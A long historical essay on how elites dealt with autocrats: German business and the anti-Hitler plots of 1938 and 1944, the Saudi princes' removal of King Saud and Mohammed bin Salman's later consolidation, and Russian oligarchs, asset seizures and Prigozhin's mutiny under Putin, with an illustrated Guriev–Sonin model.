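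Ferguson and Voth offer good evidence that investors expected firms with Nazi ties to benefit from Hitler's government. Most of the gain in those firms' share prices came after 10 February, as it became clear that the government would last. Investors' expectations may differ from the favours firms later received, and a rewarded firm may still be able to refuse the ruler something. The results also don't mean that big business put Hitler in power. Turner found that large corporate donations to the Nazis were rare before 1933.

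Firms also faced intimidation. In the spring of 1933 SA men occupied company headquarters, apparently without Hitler's approval. His order to stop reassured business leaders, much as his opera house speech would later reassure the generals. Companies, some very reluctantly, gave in to pressure to remove Jewish board members. Many people profited when Jewish owners had to sell. According to estimates in notes on Richard J. Evans's website, perhaps a fifth of these buyers paid a fair price or offered good terms, about two fifths paid the minimum allowed, and the rest effectively forced the sale, sometimes with open violence.

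The aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers refused to cooperate when Göring's new aviation ministry wanted control of his factories for rearmament. Under threat of prosecution for treason, he signed over his patents and then a majority of his shares in 1933, and the authorities banned him from Dessau, where his works were. He died in 1935, and his widow sold the remaining shares to the state. Junkers lost his position altogether, so his was not a case of capture. That term better describes the other aircraft makers, who kept their firms but depended on the ministry's orders and loans, and had seen what happened to him.

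The steel companies were harder to replace. Göring, who took charge in 1936 of preparing the economy for war, wanted them to use low-grade ore from around Salzgitter in central Germany, so that a blockade could not cut off supplies. The firms preferred richer Swedish ore and feared being left with expensive plant nobody needed. In July 1937 Göring founded a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to mine and smelt the ore, and made private firms hand over their mining rights in the area. When steel executives met in August to prepare a joint protest, he sent them telegrams warning of sabotage, and the protest collapsed.

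The Reichswerke let the state bypass the steelmakers, who kept their own works and made good profits from rearmament but could no longer block the policy by declining to invest. The bypass was expensive because the state had to pay for plant that private owners considered uneconomic. The Reichswerke later absorbed mines and factories in Austria and Czechoslovakia and became one of the largest industrial concerns in Europe.

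Early support for Hitler did not give business owners lasting protection. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had financed the Nazis before 1933. When he objected to the war in September 1939 and fled abroad, the state confiscated his property.

### The plot of 1938

The first serious military conspiracy grew out of fear of a war Germany would lose. In the summer of 1938 Hitler was preparing to attack Czechoslovakia. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, urged the senior commanders to resign together. Most agreed with him about the military risk, but Brauchitsch would not lead a collective protest. Beck resigned alone in August, and few people outside the army knew about it.

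His successor, Franz Halder, joined a plot with Witzleben, who commanded the troops around Berlin, and Hans Oster of military intelligence. They meant to seize the government quarter and arrest Hitler once he gave the order to attack, though some of the younger men planned to shoot him. An order that started a European war would have helped the plotters coordinate, because every officer would have heard it at the same moment and many would have been appalled.

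The order never came. On 30 September Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had won territory without fighting and was more popular than ever, and the conspirators could no longer tell soldiers they were preventing a disaster. They had already sent messengers to London to ask the British to stand firm, and some later blamed Britain for their failure. It is not clear that Halder would have gone through with the plot. Most of what historians know about it comes from survivors, who had reason to make it sound more advanced than it was.

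Halder had another chance in the spring of 1940, before the attack on western Europe. General Georg Thomas brought him a report on peace terms that conspirators had explored through the Vatican. According to APuZ (1954), a German political periodical, Halder returned the report with Brauchitsch's opinion attached and no comment of his own. Germany then defeated France in six weeks, which made the generals' warnings look foolish.

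### 20 July 1944

By 1944 Germany was losing the war, and Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg had become chief of staff to the Reserve Army, the troops stationed inside Germany. The post gave him access to Hitler and influence over soldiers in Berlin. He and his fellow conspirators planned to use Valkyrie, an official plan for mobilising those troops against internal unrest. They would kill Hitler, blame party leaders for a coup and send out the Valkyrie orders. Most officers would then help to overthrow the regime while believing they were defending it, so the conspirators needed to recruit only a few in advance.

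Stauffenberg flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 20 July with two explosive charges. He had lost an eye, his right hand and two fingers of his left hand in the war. He was interrupted and had to hurry, so he primed only one of the charges. He put his briefcase under the conference table, left the room on a pretext and saw the explosion at about 12.40. Somebody had apparently moved the case behind a heavy table support, and the open windows of the wooden hut let out much of the blast. Four men died, but Hitler survived with burst eardrums and minor injuries.

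Stauffenberg flew back to Berlin certain that Hitler was dead. His colleagues in Berlin had received an unclear telephone message suggesting that Hitler had survived, and they lost some three hours by waiting until about four o'clock to issue the orders. They also failed to cut off Hitler's headquarters for long. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, telephoned Keitel, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to take part. The plotters locked him up and sent the orders without him. Commanders across Germany soon received contradictory instructions from Berlin and from Keitel, and most obeyed Keitel or waited.

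The plotters also failed to seize the radio, which announced early in the evening that Hitler had survived. Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion had begun to seal off the government quarter. Remer went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who put him through to Hitler by telephone. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, and the plotters lost their main force in the capital.

In Paris, where the military commander was in the plot, soldiers arrested more than a thousand SS and security police with little difficulty. Kluge, who by then commanded the western front, would have joined the plot if Hitler had been dead. He backed out when he learned that Hitler was alive, and the prisoners went free.

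Around midnight officers loyal to Hitler freed Fromm. He had known enough about the plot to be in danger, and he had Stauffenberg and three others shot at once in the courtyard. The regime still executed Fromm in March 1945. Beck tried to shoot himself and failed, and a soldier killed him. Guderian sat with other senior officers on a court that expelled suspects from the army so that a political court could try them. Witzleben was hanged in August. Kluge killed himself, and Rommel took poison in October after Hitler's emissaries offered him a choice between suicide and a trial. The regime killed about 200 people for links to the plot and arrested many of their relatives. It also stopped the secret allowances to several families and told Witzleben's family to pay money back. The SS leader Heinrich Himmler took over the Reserve Army.

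### Coercion and shared aims

Fear explains much of what elites did after June 1934, and almost everything they did after July 1944. It explains much less of what they did in 1933, when conservatives still had the support of the president and the army and held a majority in the cabinet. They helped Hitler because they wanted much of what he promised: rearmament, the end of the 1919 peace settlement, and the destruction of the left. The historian Hans Mommsen accordingly sees complicity as much more widespread than it appears in accounts centred on Hitler.

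When generals and conservatives disagreed with Hitler, it was often about timing and risk. In 1937 Blomberg and Fritsch did not object on moral grounds to conquering Czechoslovakia. In 1941 senior officers passed on orders to shoot captured Soviet political officers, and many commanders cooperated with the SS units that were murdering Jews. Carl Goerdeler, whom the conspirators of 1944 intended to make chancellor, hoped for much of the war that a peace settlement would let Germany keep Austria and the Sudetenland.

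Elites could most easily have stopped Hitler early in his rule, when they had the least desire to. By the time a determined minority wanted to stop him, he commanded the army directly, the SS had its own divisions, and no president could dismiss him. Some of that minority had stopped weighing their chances. Henning von Tresckow, a staff officer who had turned against the regime partly because of the mass murders in the east, sent word to Stauffenberg in the summer of 1944 that the attempt to kill Hitler had to go ahead even if it was bound to fail.

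## The Saudi royal family, 1964 and 2015 to 2020

In November 1964 the princes of Saudi Arabia deposed King Saud and put his half-brother Faisal on the throne. The princes controlled ministries and tribal soldiers, and the senior clerics, or *ulama*, backed them. Half a century later Mohammed bin Salman, a grandson of the kingdom's founder, took the ministries and soldiers away from rival relatives, and the family did not stop him.

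### How the family removed a king

Saud succeeded his father, Ibn Saud, in 1953, with Faisal as crown prince. Parker Hart, a former American ambassador, estimated in an oral history published by the archive ADST that by 1958 the royal family and its hangers-on were spending about 60 per cent of the country's oil income. On 5 March that year Egypt and Syria exposed a Saudi plot against their new union, and a Syrian official showed a crowd a cheque that he said Saud had written to have Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, killed. The family met in Riyadh on 24 March and, according to the CIA, transferred most of Saud's powers to Faisal.

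Saud got those powers back. Faisal had cut the royal share of oil income to about 14 per cent, which lost him friends, while Saud paid for building projects that pleased the tribes. Faisal resigned in December 1960 but returned a year later, when Saud went abroad for medical treatment. This time he replaced Saud's people. In 1962 he dropped some of Saud's sons from the council of ministers and brought in his half-brothers Fahd and Sultan. By the end of 1963 another half-brother, Abdullah, had replaced one of Saud's sons as commander of the National Guard, which recruited from tribes loyal to the family.

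The change of command mattered in March 1964, when Faisal sent Saud an ultimatum through the kingdom's chief cleric, the Grand Mufti. Henderson's *After King Abdullah* describes what followed. Saud refused to accept Faisal's authority and mobilised his Royal Guard. Faisal had the much stronger National Guard surround it, and the Royal Guard surrendered. The ulama then issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, that gave Faisal executive power but left Saud the title of king. In the autumn Saud tried again to recover his powers, and the princes and clerics deposed him. Faisal was travelling in the desert while they deliberated, so he could accept the throne as the family's choice.

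Mann's *King Without a Kingdom* (2013) uses American, British and Israeli archives to show how few people took part in the deposition. Only 72 of the thousands of princes signed the deposition order, and 12 religious leaders completed it. Mann concludes that Faisal could not have become king without the clerics. Henderson is more sceptical of the clerics' independence, because the king appoints the leading ones and they have never defied a consensus of the senior princes. By his account, the Royal Guard had surrendered before the clerics issued the March fatwa, which suggests that they legitimised a victory Faisal had already won.

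The regular army's role is less clear. Mann writes that officers were not involved in the deposition, while Brooks Wrampelmeier, an American diplomat who arrived that September, recalled that army units were with the National Guard around Saud's palace. Saud stayed in the palace after losing the throne and armed his sons and guards. The National Guard stormed the palace, and by 28 November eleven of his sons had sworn allegiance to Faisal. Saud himself swore allegiance in January 1965 and went into exile.

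### Brothers with armies

For the next fifty years, every new king was one of the half-brothers who had backed Faisal: Khalid, Fahd, Abdullah and Salman. Brookings, the Washington research institute, calls this group the "party of Faisal". The throne passed from brother to brother, roughly by age, though the family skipped men it thought unsuitable. A prince who lost an argument could therefore expect that he or an ally might be king one day.

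Each of the main armed forces also had its own prince, an example of counterbalancing.

| Force | Prince in charge | Later control |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Sultan, 1962 to 2011 | Salman, then his son Mohammed from January 2015 |
| Interior ministry | Nayef, 1975 to 2012 | Nayef's son Mohammed, until June 2017 |
| National Guard | Abdullah, from 1962 or 1963 to 2010 | Abdullah's son Mutaib, until November 2017 |

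Fahd, Sultan, Nayef and Salman were four of the Sudairi Seven, full brothers named after their mother's family. Abdullah had no full brother, and the National Guard was his main protection against them. *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written in about 1971, describes how the government kept the regular army away from Riyadh and placed National Guard units where they could intercept it. At the time, the Guard had no tanks or artillery. By 2013, according to Brookings, it had armoured vehicles, helicopters and more than 100,000 men, and was stronger than the regular army.

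In about 1977 Fahd reportedly offered to make Abdullah his crown prince if he gave up the National Guard. Abdullah refused because, Henderson explains, he thought Sultan's army could physically stop him from taking the throne if he no longer had the Guard. Fahd became king in 1982 and named him crown prince anyway. In 1992 Fahd issued a Basic Law that allowed a king to dismiss his heir by decree. This alarmed Abdullah, but Fahd never used the power against him, probably in part because of the National Guard.

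Because the princes had their own troops, they shared power and not just spoils, but the arrangement depended on particular men. Washington Institute research describes the forces as personal fiefdoms whose ageing holders were passing responsibility to their sons. No rule stopped a king from dismissing those sons. In 2006 King Abdullah announced an Allegiance Council to help choose future crown princes. It had a seat for each surviving son of Ibn Saud and one for the family of each dead son, but it had no troops of its own.

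### How Mohammed bin Salman took it apart

Salman became king in January 2015, aged 79. He had been defence minister since Sultan's death in 2011, and now gave the ministry to his son Mohammed, who was 29 and had never run a large department. The appointment took no ministry from any other branch of the family. Mohammed also became chief of the royal court, which let him decide who saw the king, and chairman of a new committee on the economy. Two of the late King Abdullah's sons lost their governorships in the same week.

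In April Salman dismissed his crown prince, Muqrin, a half-brother who commanded no armed force. He promoted Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister, to crown prince, so the relative best able to object benefited from the change. He made Mohammed bin Salman deputy crown prince. Dawn noted that the National Guard was now the only strategic body under a prince from another faction.

In June 2017, the king's men held Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef overnight in a palace. Henderson (2019), in *A Fifty-Year Reign?*, cites reports that Mohammed bin Salman took away Mohammed bin Nayef's telephones and diabetes medicine until he agreed to step down. State media announced that 31 of the Allegiance Council's 34 members had approved Mohammed bin Salman as crown prince. Henderson heard that the council had not met and that the royal court had collected votes by telephone or messenger. If so, each prince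 had to answer the king without knowing what the others would say.

Salman also changed the succession rules so that none of his other descendants could follow Mohammed as king. This gave the other branches some hope that the throne would return to them, but a later king can change the rules again. Mohammed bin Nayef's branch kept the title of interior minister, which went to one of his nephews, a man in his early thirties. A month later the king bypassed the ministry by moving counterterrorism and domestic intelligence to a new agency that reported to him.

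On 4 November 2017 Salman dismissed Mutaib from the National Guard and replaced him with a prince from a minor branch. Al-Monitor (2017) judged this the most important event of that night, because the National Guard had been the power base of Abdullah's branch for over half a century. Mutaib could not use it to defend himself because he was already in custody.

### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

The same evening the king created an anti-corruption committee under Mohammed bin Salman, with power to arrest people, freeze their accounts and ban them from travelling. The police held many of those they arrested at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The detainees included Prince Mutaib and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the kingdom's best-known investor. Also detained were Adel Fakeih, the economy minister; Ibrahim al-Assaf, a former finance minister; Bakr bin Laden, who headed the country's largest construction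 group; and Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled the broadcaster MBC.

In January 2018 the attorney general, Saud al-Mojeb, said that the authorities had summoned 381 people, many of them only as witnesses, and still held 56. He valued the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals, about $107 billion, in property, companies, securities and cash. A year later the royal court gave the same total for the settlements and said that 87 people had confessed and settled, while eight had refused to settle and faced prosecution.

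Outsiders could confirm only a small part of the claimed total, because the state published no list of who had settled or what they had handed over. The finance minister reported receipts of about 50 billion riyals in 2018, an eighth of that total. The state also took a stake of roughly 36 per cent in the Binladin construction group. Mutaib left after a few weeks and reportedly paid about $1 billion, apparently from commissions on National Guard equipment.

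The New York Times reported in March 2018 that at least 17 detainees had needed hospital treatment for physical abuse, and that one, Major General Ali al-Qahtani, an aide to one of King Abdullah's sons, had died in custody. The government denied all allegations of abuse. Alwaleed told a reporter shortly before his release that he had been treated well, but he was still a prisoner at the time. Even detainees who were not abused had to negotiate with a committee that controlled their release and their bank accounts, so a settlement is weak evidence of guilt.

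Mohammed bin Salman could accuse all three groups of corruption because they made money together. A minister might award a contract to a company that paid a prince a commission, and such corruption was common enough to make almost any arrest plausible. Arresting only princes would have looked like a family quarrel and might have left their rich friends free to help them. Arresting members of all three groups at once cut the princes off from their money and from officials, and it gave each detainee a reason to settle before the others informed on him. Mutaib lost his position. Alwaleed kept his investment company and later praised the crown prince in public, which looks more like capture than a purge.

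### Why the family did not repeat 1964

RealClearHistory's *Exposed Covert Op Changed Everything in Middle East* (2022) compares Saud's failed plot of 1958 with the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi government agents killed him in the country's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. American senators briefed by the CIA were convinced that Mohammed bin Salman was responsible, though he denied ordering the murder. Mohammed bin Salman kept all his powers, whereas Saud had lost most of his within three weeks of the scandal over his plot.

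The king's support is part of the explanation. In 1958 and 1964 the princes were moving against an unpopular king, and Faisal was already crown prince. From 2015 King Salman made every important change by decree, so opponents of his son Mohammed would have had to defy or depose the king as well. Al-Rasheed (2017) thought that Mohammed would inherit the throne only if his father made no further changes to the succession. But royal authority cannot have been enough by itself, because Saud was also king and promoted his own sons, but he still lost the throne.

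Unlike Salman, Saud faced a group of half-brothers who controlled ministries and troops and were used to acting together. Sultan died in 2011, Nayef in 2012 and Abdullah in 2015, leaving Salman as the last of the group. Their sons had inherited posts, but these cousins had never removed a ruler together. This generational change probably best explains why Salman's decrees met so little resistance, though his choices also mattered, because he could have rebuilt a collective leadership among the cousins and chose not to.

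Those cousins were also divided. Mohammed bin Nayef rose when Muqrin fell, and Mutaib kept the National Guard when Mohammed bin Nayef fell. If Mohammed bin Nayef and Mutaib had joined forces in 2015 or 2016, they would have controlled the interior ministry's forces and the National Guard against a defence ministry with an inexperienced head. Stalin's rivals missed similar chances in the 1920s, but the cousins may have had less warning than they did, since nobody outside the king's circle could be sure how far he meant to go.

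Speed helped in each operation more than it did overall. Mohammed bin Nayef and Mutaib were in custody before they could rally anyone, but more than two years passed between the first changes and the last, long enough for the family to organise.

It is harder to judge how much popular support mattered. Most Saudis were young, and many welcomed cinemas, jobs and an attack on rich princes. Hart thought public opinion had also favoured Faisal in 1961. But Saudi Arabia has no free polls or national elections, and the police arrested prominent clerics and other critics in September 2017, so silence is not good evidence of approval. Popularity may have discouraged princes from appealing to the public, but it could not have protected Mohammed bin Salman from a National Guard under a hostile commander.

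By 2018 the family also lacked an obvious replacement. Henderson names Mohammed bin Nayef and the king's brother Ahmed as possible figureheads, but Mohammed bin Nayef was out of office and Ahmed had a reputation for disorganisation. That year Ahmed appeared to distance himself from the king and crown prince in front of protesters in London. In March 2020 royal guards detained both men. According to some reports there had been a coup plot, while according to others the arrests were a warning to the family. Officials gave no public explanation at the time. Neither man commanded troops by then, so the arrests look like a precaution for the king's death, when senior princes would have to swear allegiance to his successor.

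King Salman made Mohammed prime minister in September 2022, and another son, Khalid, took over the defence ministry. In July 2026 a third son, Abdulaziz, added the industry ministry to the energy ministry he already held, according to Arab News' *King Salman issues royal decrees* (2026). A month later the king renewed the cabinet for four years with Mohammed as chairman and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

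## Russia's business owners and commanders under Putin, 2000 to 2026

In October 2003, Russian security officers boarded a private jet at a Siberian airport and arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in the country. Vladimir Putin had been president for less than four years. Business owners had helped keep his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, in office, and most of them had supported Putin too. After the arrest, they kept their companies only as long as the Kremlin let them.

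### The understanding of 2000

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money and borrowed from a few banks, with shares in oil and metals companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks, which ran the auctions for the shares, mostly ended up with them at low prices. The next year the same bankers financed much of Yeltsin's re-election campaign, and those who controlled television channels used them to support him. One of the bankers, Boris Berezovsky, boasted that seven of them controlled half the economy. Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators and Oligarchs*, call this a "non-academic estimate" and cite a later one, that 22 business groups controlled 40 per cent of the economy in 2003. They use the word *oligarch* for an owner who is very rich and plays a part in national politics.

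Putin needed the oligarchs less than Yeltsin had, because he was popular with voters and had allies in the FSB, the domestic security service he had once headed. On 28 July 2000 he met 21 business leaders in the Kremlin. By most accounts they understood that he would not reopen the privatisations of the 1990s if they paid their taxes and stayed out of politics. Nobody published the terms and the owners could not enforce them, so the arrangement let them keep their wealth but gave them no share of power.

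The business owners had just seen what could happen to an owner who crossed Putin. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, a national television channel that had criticised the war in Chechnya and mocked Putin with a puppet. In June the authorities arrested him on a fraud charge and held him for three days. He then agreed to sell his media group to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, and the press minister signed an annex to the contract promising to end the prosecution. Gusinsky left for Spain the same week as the Kremlin meeting. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state had used his detention to make him sell.

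Berezovsky had helped bring Putin to power, and he held 49 per cent of ORT, the main state channel. In August 2000 the channel criticised Putin's slow response to the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*. Berezovsky came under pressure to give up his shares and left Russia later that year. Roman Abramovich, an oil magnate and his former partner, bought the stake. Britain gave Berezovsky asylum in 2003. Both exiles had held large stakes in television channels, which can decide a politician's career, so owners of oil wells and smelters could still think of them as special cases.

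### Yukos

Khodorkovsky had acquired the oil company Yukos through the auctions of the 1990s, and by 2003 it produced nearly a fifth of Russia's oil. He financed opposition parties, and members of parliament friendly to Yukos helped block higher oil taxes. At a televised Kremlin meeting in February 2003, he complained to Putin about corruption and questioned a purchase by the state oil company, Rosneft. He was also arranging a merger with Abramovich's company, Sibneft, and discussing the sale of a large stake to an American firm. Writers disagree about which of these led to his arrest. They are hard to separate because foreign partners and friends in parliament would each have made him harder to control.

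After the arrest, Russia's main business association asked Putin for an explanation. He told people to stop the "hysteria" and refused to bargain over the work of prosecutors. Public protest from other owners soon faded. Most of them had also bought state property cheaply in the 1990s, so prosecutors could have found something to charge them with.

The authorities then used tax claims to destroy the company. Yukos had sold its oil through shell companies in low-tax regions of Russia, as some of its competitors did, and the tax ministry treated the profits as Yukos's. The claims for 2000 to 2004 eventually exceeded $20 billion. Courts froze Yukos's assets, which made it harder for the company to pay, and bailiffs put its main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, up for auction.

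The only bidder at the auction on 19 December 2004 was Baikalfinansgrup, an unknown company registered less than two weeks earlier. It paid $9.35 billion, well below the range that an investment bank had estimated for the government. Within days Baikalfinansgrup was bought by Rosneft, whose chairman, Igor Sechin, was Putin's deputy chief of staff. Rosneft later bought most of what remained of Yukos in bankruptcy sales, and grew from a middling producer into the largest oil company in Russia.

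In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found parts of the tax proceedings against Yukos unfair and the enforcement disproportionate, but did not find enough proof that the motive was political. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, and awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

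Abramovich had cooperated with the Kremlin. In 2005 Gazprom paid about $13 billion for control of Sibneft, most of which belonged to him and his partners. Both oil companies passed to the state within about a year, but Abramovich came out of the sale as one of the richest men in the world.

### Guriev and Sonin's model

Guriev and Sonin explain why owners would support a ruler who could do this to them. They start from the fact that oligarchs also threaten one another. Where courts are weak, each can bribe judges and officials to take a rival's property. Suppose two owners, A and B, can either run their businesses or prey on each other. The figures below are illustrative but satisfy the paper's conditions. Each pair gives A's income first.

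| | B produces | B preys on A |
|---|---|---|
| A produces | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| A preys on B | 13, 2 | 6, 6 |

A and B each earn more by preying, whatever the other does, so both prey and end up with 6 each. Each could have had 10 if neither preyed. Both would therefore like a ruler who protects property, which costs the ruler 2.

In the model, either owner alone can remove a weak ruler. Such a ruler cannot stop anyone from preying, so each owner still gets 6. A strong ruler has popular support of his own, and only both owners acting together can remove him, so he needs the support of only one. He protects property, which leaves 18 to divide after his costs. He can give one owner 6, the amount that owner would get if the ruler fell, take everything from the other and keep 12. Neither owner knows in advance which of them will lose, so each expects 3 on average.

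Sometimes an owner is able to dictate the deal instead. He then takes all 18 and leaves nothing for the ruler or the other owner, so each owner expects 9 on average. If replacing a ruler costs nothing, the owners prefer a strong one only when

Δ > *r* × (1 − *μ*)/*μ*,

where Δ is the total gain from protecting property, *r* is an owner's income when both prey and *μ* is the chance that an owner dictates the terms. Here Δ and *r* are both 6, so *μ* must be above one half. Otherwise the owners choose a weak ruler and go on preying on each other, even though a strong one would raise total income from 12 to 18. They would most like a ruler who is strong enough to protect their property from rivals but too weak to take it himself. Guriev and Sonin show that no ruler in their model can credibly promise both.

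Wrongly choosing a strong ruler is worse than wrongly choosing a weak one, because the owners cannot undo it. If they come to regret the choice and one owner moves against the ruler, the other does better by asking the ruler for a bribe than by joining in. The same inability to cooperate that led them to choose him keeps him in power. In an unstable economy, owners therefore have a reason to keep a weak ruler, since they can always replace him with a stronger one later.

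Much of the Russian record fits Guriev and Sonin's model. They argue that by the late 1990s the oligarchs had taken what assets they could and wanted to invest in them, so most supported Putin's promise of law and order. He then became independent of them. Of the seven bankers Berezovsky named, one had lost influence before Putin came to power, two went into exile and one went to prison. The others did not unite against Putin. But Guriev and Sonin built the model with Russia in mind, so its fit with the Russian record is not an independent test.

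Other parts of the model fit less well. Yeltsin and his circle, not the oligarchs, chose Putin, voters elected him, and his hold on the security services came from neither money nor votes. The ruler in the model picks his victims at random, whereas Putin's early victims had mostly challenged him, so other owners could hope to stay safe by keeping quiet. The model also assumes that all the owners together could remove a strong ruler, which is doubtful after Yukos because they had no troops. Finally, a strong ruler in the model protects the surviving owners from one another, but Russian businessmen kept using police and courts to seize rivals' firms.

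### Why sanctions did not turn owners against Putin

On 24 February 2022, hours after ordering the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin gathered leading billionaires in the Kremlin. Western governments later froze the foreign assets of most of those present and banned them from travelling, partly in the hope that they would press him to stop. Business owners had been unable to protect Khodorkovsky in 2003, when they were richer relative to the state and Putin was weaker, so it was never clear how they would change his mind about a war.

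Sanctions also weakened one of the business owners' few sources of leverage, the threat to move their wealth abroad, because many now had nowhere to move it. In September 2026 a deputy prime minister, Yuri Trutnev, told Putin that 138 companies had brought assets worth 6.2 trillion roubles back to Russia, according to Expert's *Юрий Трутнев сообщил о возвращении в РФ активов 138 компаний* (2026). Trutnev credited growing trust in the homeland, but fear of losing the assets to sanctions is a more obvious explanation.

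Business owners could break with Putin, but they could be fairly sure of losing their Russian businesses and could not know whether the West would accept them. The banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the war in Ukraine in April 2022 and said he then had to sell his stake in his bank for about 3 per cent of its real value. Arkady Volozh, a founder of the internet company Yandex, condemned the war in August 2023, and the European Union lifted its sanctions on him seven months later.

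The other danger was prosecution. In 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the usual ten-year time limit did not protect property that officials had gained corruptly. The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) notes that five of the twenty richest Russians work or have worked in the ruling system. Vadim Moshkovich, who founded the farming company Rusagro, sat in the upper house of parliament from 2006 to 2014 and attended the Kremlin meeting on the day of the invasion. The authorities arrested him for fraud in March 2025, and in May 2026 a court confiscated his family's 49 per cent stake in Rusagro because he had combined public office with business. People who knew him asked Putin to intervene, but Putin declined.

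Moshkovich had at times criticised farm policy, but the gold magnate Konstantin Strukov seemed entirely loyal. Strukov belonged to the ruling party and had received a state honour from Putin in 2021, but he lost his companies in 2025. Silence no longer reliably protected business owners, although speaking out was still more dangerous. bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026) cites a count by the research centre Cedar, which found that 30 of the 311 Russians on the Forbes list faced nationalisation, attempted nationalisation or a forced sale between 2014 and 2025. The others could still hope to escape this, and would have risked a great deal by defending the owners who were targeted.

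Some people gained from the seizures. In July 2023 the state took over the Russian business of the French food company Danone and put a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov in charge. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin's inner circle routinely handed control* (2026) examined the 50 largest nationalised companies awaiting sale and found that most had new chief executives, typically people linked to the Kremlin. NV's *No one is safe* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Cedar's director as saying that more than 90 per cent of confiscated assets go to state corporations or Putin's longtime friends. If so, new property helps to explain the loyalty of a small group around Putin, but fear must matter more for most other owners.

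### How much the state has taken

The best estimate of total asset seizures from the invasion to August 2026 is about 6 trillion roubles, or roughly $70 billion. It combines two counts. Cedar found that prosecutors had tried to seize assets worth more than 4.99 trillion roubles between early 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Fakeoff's *Who Will Own Russia After War*. The Moscow law firm NSP counted another 980 billion roubles of seizures in the first eight months of 2026, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026). The total is rough because it adds assets that prosecutors sought, in Cedar's count, to assets that the state took, in NSP's.

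The true figure may well be higher, as NSP warns that it cannot trace every case. It found about 1.9 trillion roubles of seizures in corruption cases between January 2025 and August 2026, while Russia's prosecutor general put the total for such cases at more than 3 trillion over eighteen months, according to RT's *Гуцан* (2026). NV repeats a figure of more than 7 trillion roubles for the whole campaign but does not name a source.

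The value of seizures was lower in 2026 than in 2025, when NSP counted 3.1 trillion roubles. A partner at the firm said this was because many of the largest companies were already in state hands. The number of corruption cases rose from 13 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 and 54 in the first eight months of 2026. Prosecutors increasingly pursued the property of former officials, regardless of their wealth.

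In 2026 Putin also signed a decree letting the state take temporary control of refineries, communications systems and other important sites if their owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones. He denied that this meant nationalisation, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин заявил об отсутствии планов по национализации критической инфраструктуры* (2026). NV reports that by October the richest owners had made "voluntary" contributions of hundreds of billions of roubles to the state budget.

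### Prigozhin's mutiny

The most serious challenge to Putin's authority during the war came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with his own soldiers. He had served time in Soviet prisons, opened restaurants in St Petersburg and grown rich on state catering contracts. In 2014 he founded the Wagner Group with Dmitry Utkin, a former military intelligence officer. Russian law forbids mercenaries, so the government could deny responsibility for what Wagner did in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Putin later said the state had paid Wagner's full costs, including 86 billion roubles in the year to May 2023.

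Wagner became much more important after the army's failures in Ukraine in 2022. Prigozhin toured prisons and offered convicts a pardon for six months at the front. By early 2023 American officials put his force in Ukraine at about 50,000, most of them convicts. He had a second source of supplies and recruits, a large following on social media and commanders who answered to him. Wagner gave Putin a way to bypass the generals, and for months he let Prigozhin insult them in public. Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition while his men died taking the town of Bakhmut.

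On 10 June 2023, soon after Bakhmut fell, Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the Defence Ministry by 1 July, and Putin publicly supported him. Prigozhin refused. If he waited to act, he would lose Wagner, the force that gave him bargaining power. His mutiny was an unusual form of the guardianship dilemma because it came from the counterweight to the regular army rather than the army itself.

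On 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the army had fired missiles at a Wagner camp. He announced a "march for justice" against the military leadership and insisted that it was not a coup. Early the next morning his men entered Rostov-on-Don and occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District, which was directing much of the war. They met almost no resistance. A video showed him lecturing a deputy defence minister and a senior general there. Another column set off for Moscow, about 1,000 kilometres to the north.

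No large army unit joined Prigozhin, and hardly any ground troops tried to stop him. Aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot down several helicopters and a command plane, killing at least ten airmen. Workers dug up a motorway to slow the column. General Sergei Surovikin, who was thought to be close to Prigozhin, recorded an appeal for the fighters to turn back. Governors and members of parliament declared their loyalty to Putin, many only after he had gone on television to call the mutiny treason.

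Many commanders may have been waiting to see who would win. Prigozhin made waiting easier by denouncing Shoigu and Gerasimov but not, at first, Putin. The commanders' passivity does not prove that they sympathised with him, because most combat troops were in Ukraine, and others may have lacked orders or been unwilling to shoot men they regarded as heroes.

That evening Prigozhin ordered the column to turn round, by his own account about 200 kilometres from Moscow. No senior commander or official had joined him. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, had negotiated a deal under which the authorities would drop the charges, Prigozhin would go to Belarus and his men could sign army contracts. Once the column had dispersed, Prigozhin had no means of making Putin keep the deal. On 23 August his plane crashed north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people aboard, including Utkin. American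 officials thought an explosion had probably brought it down. The Kremlin denied responsibility, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had gone off inside the plane.

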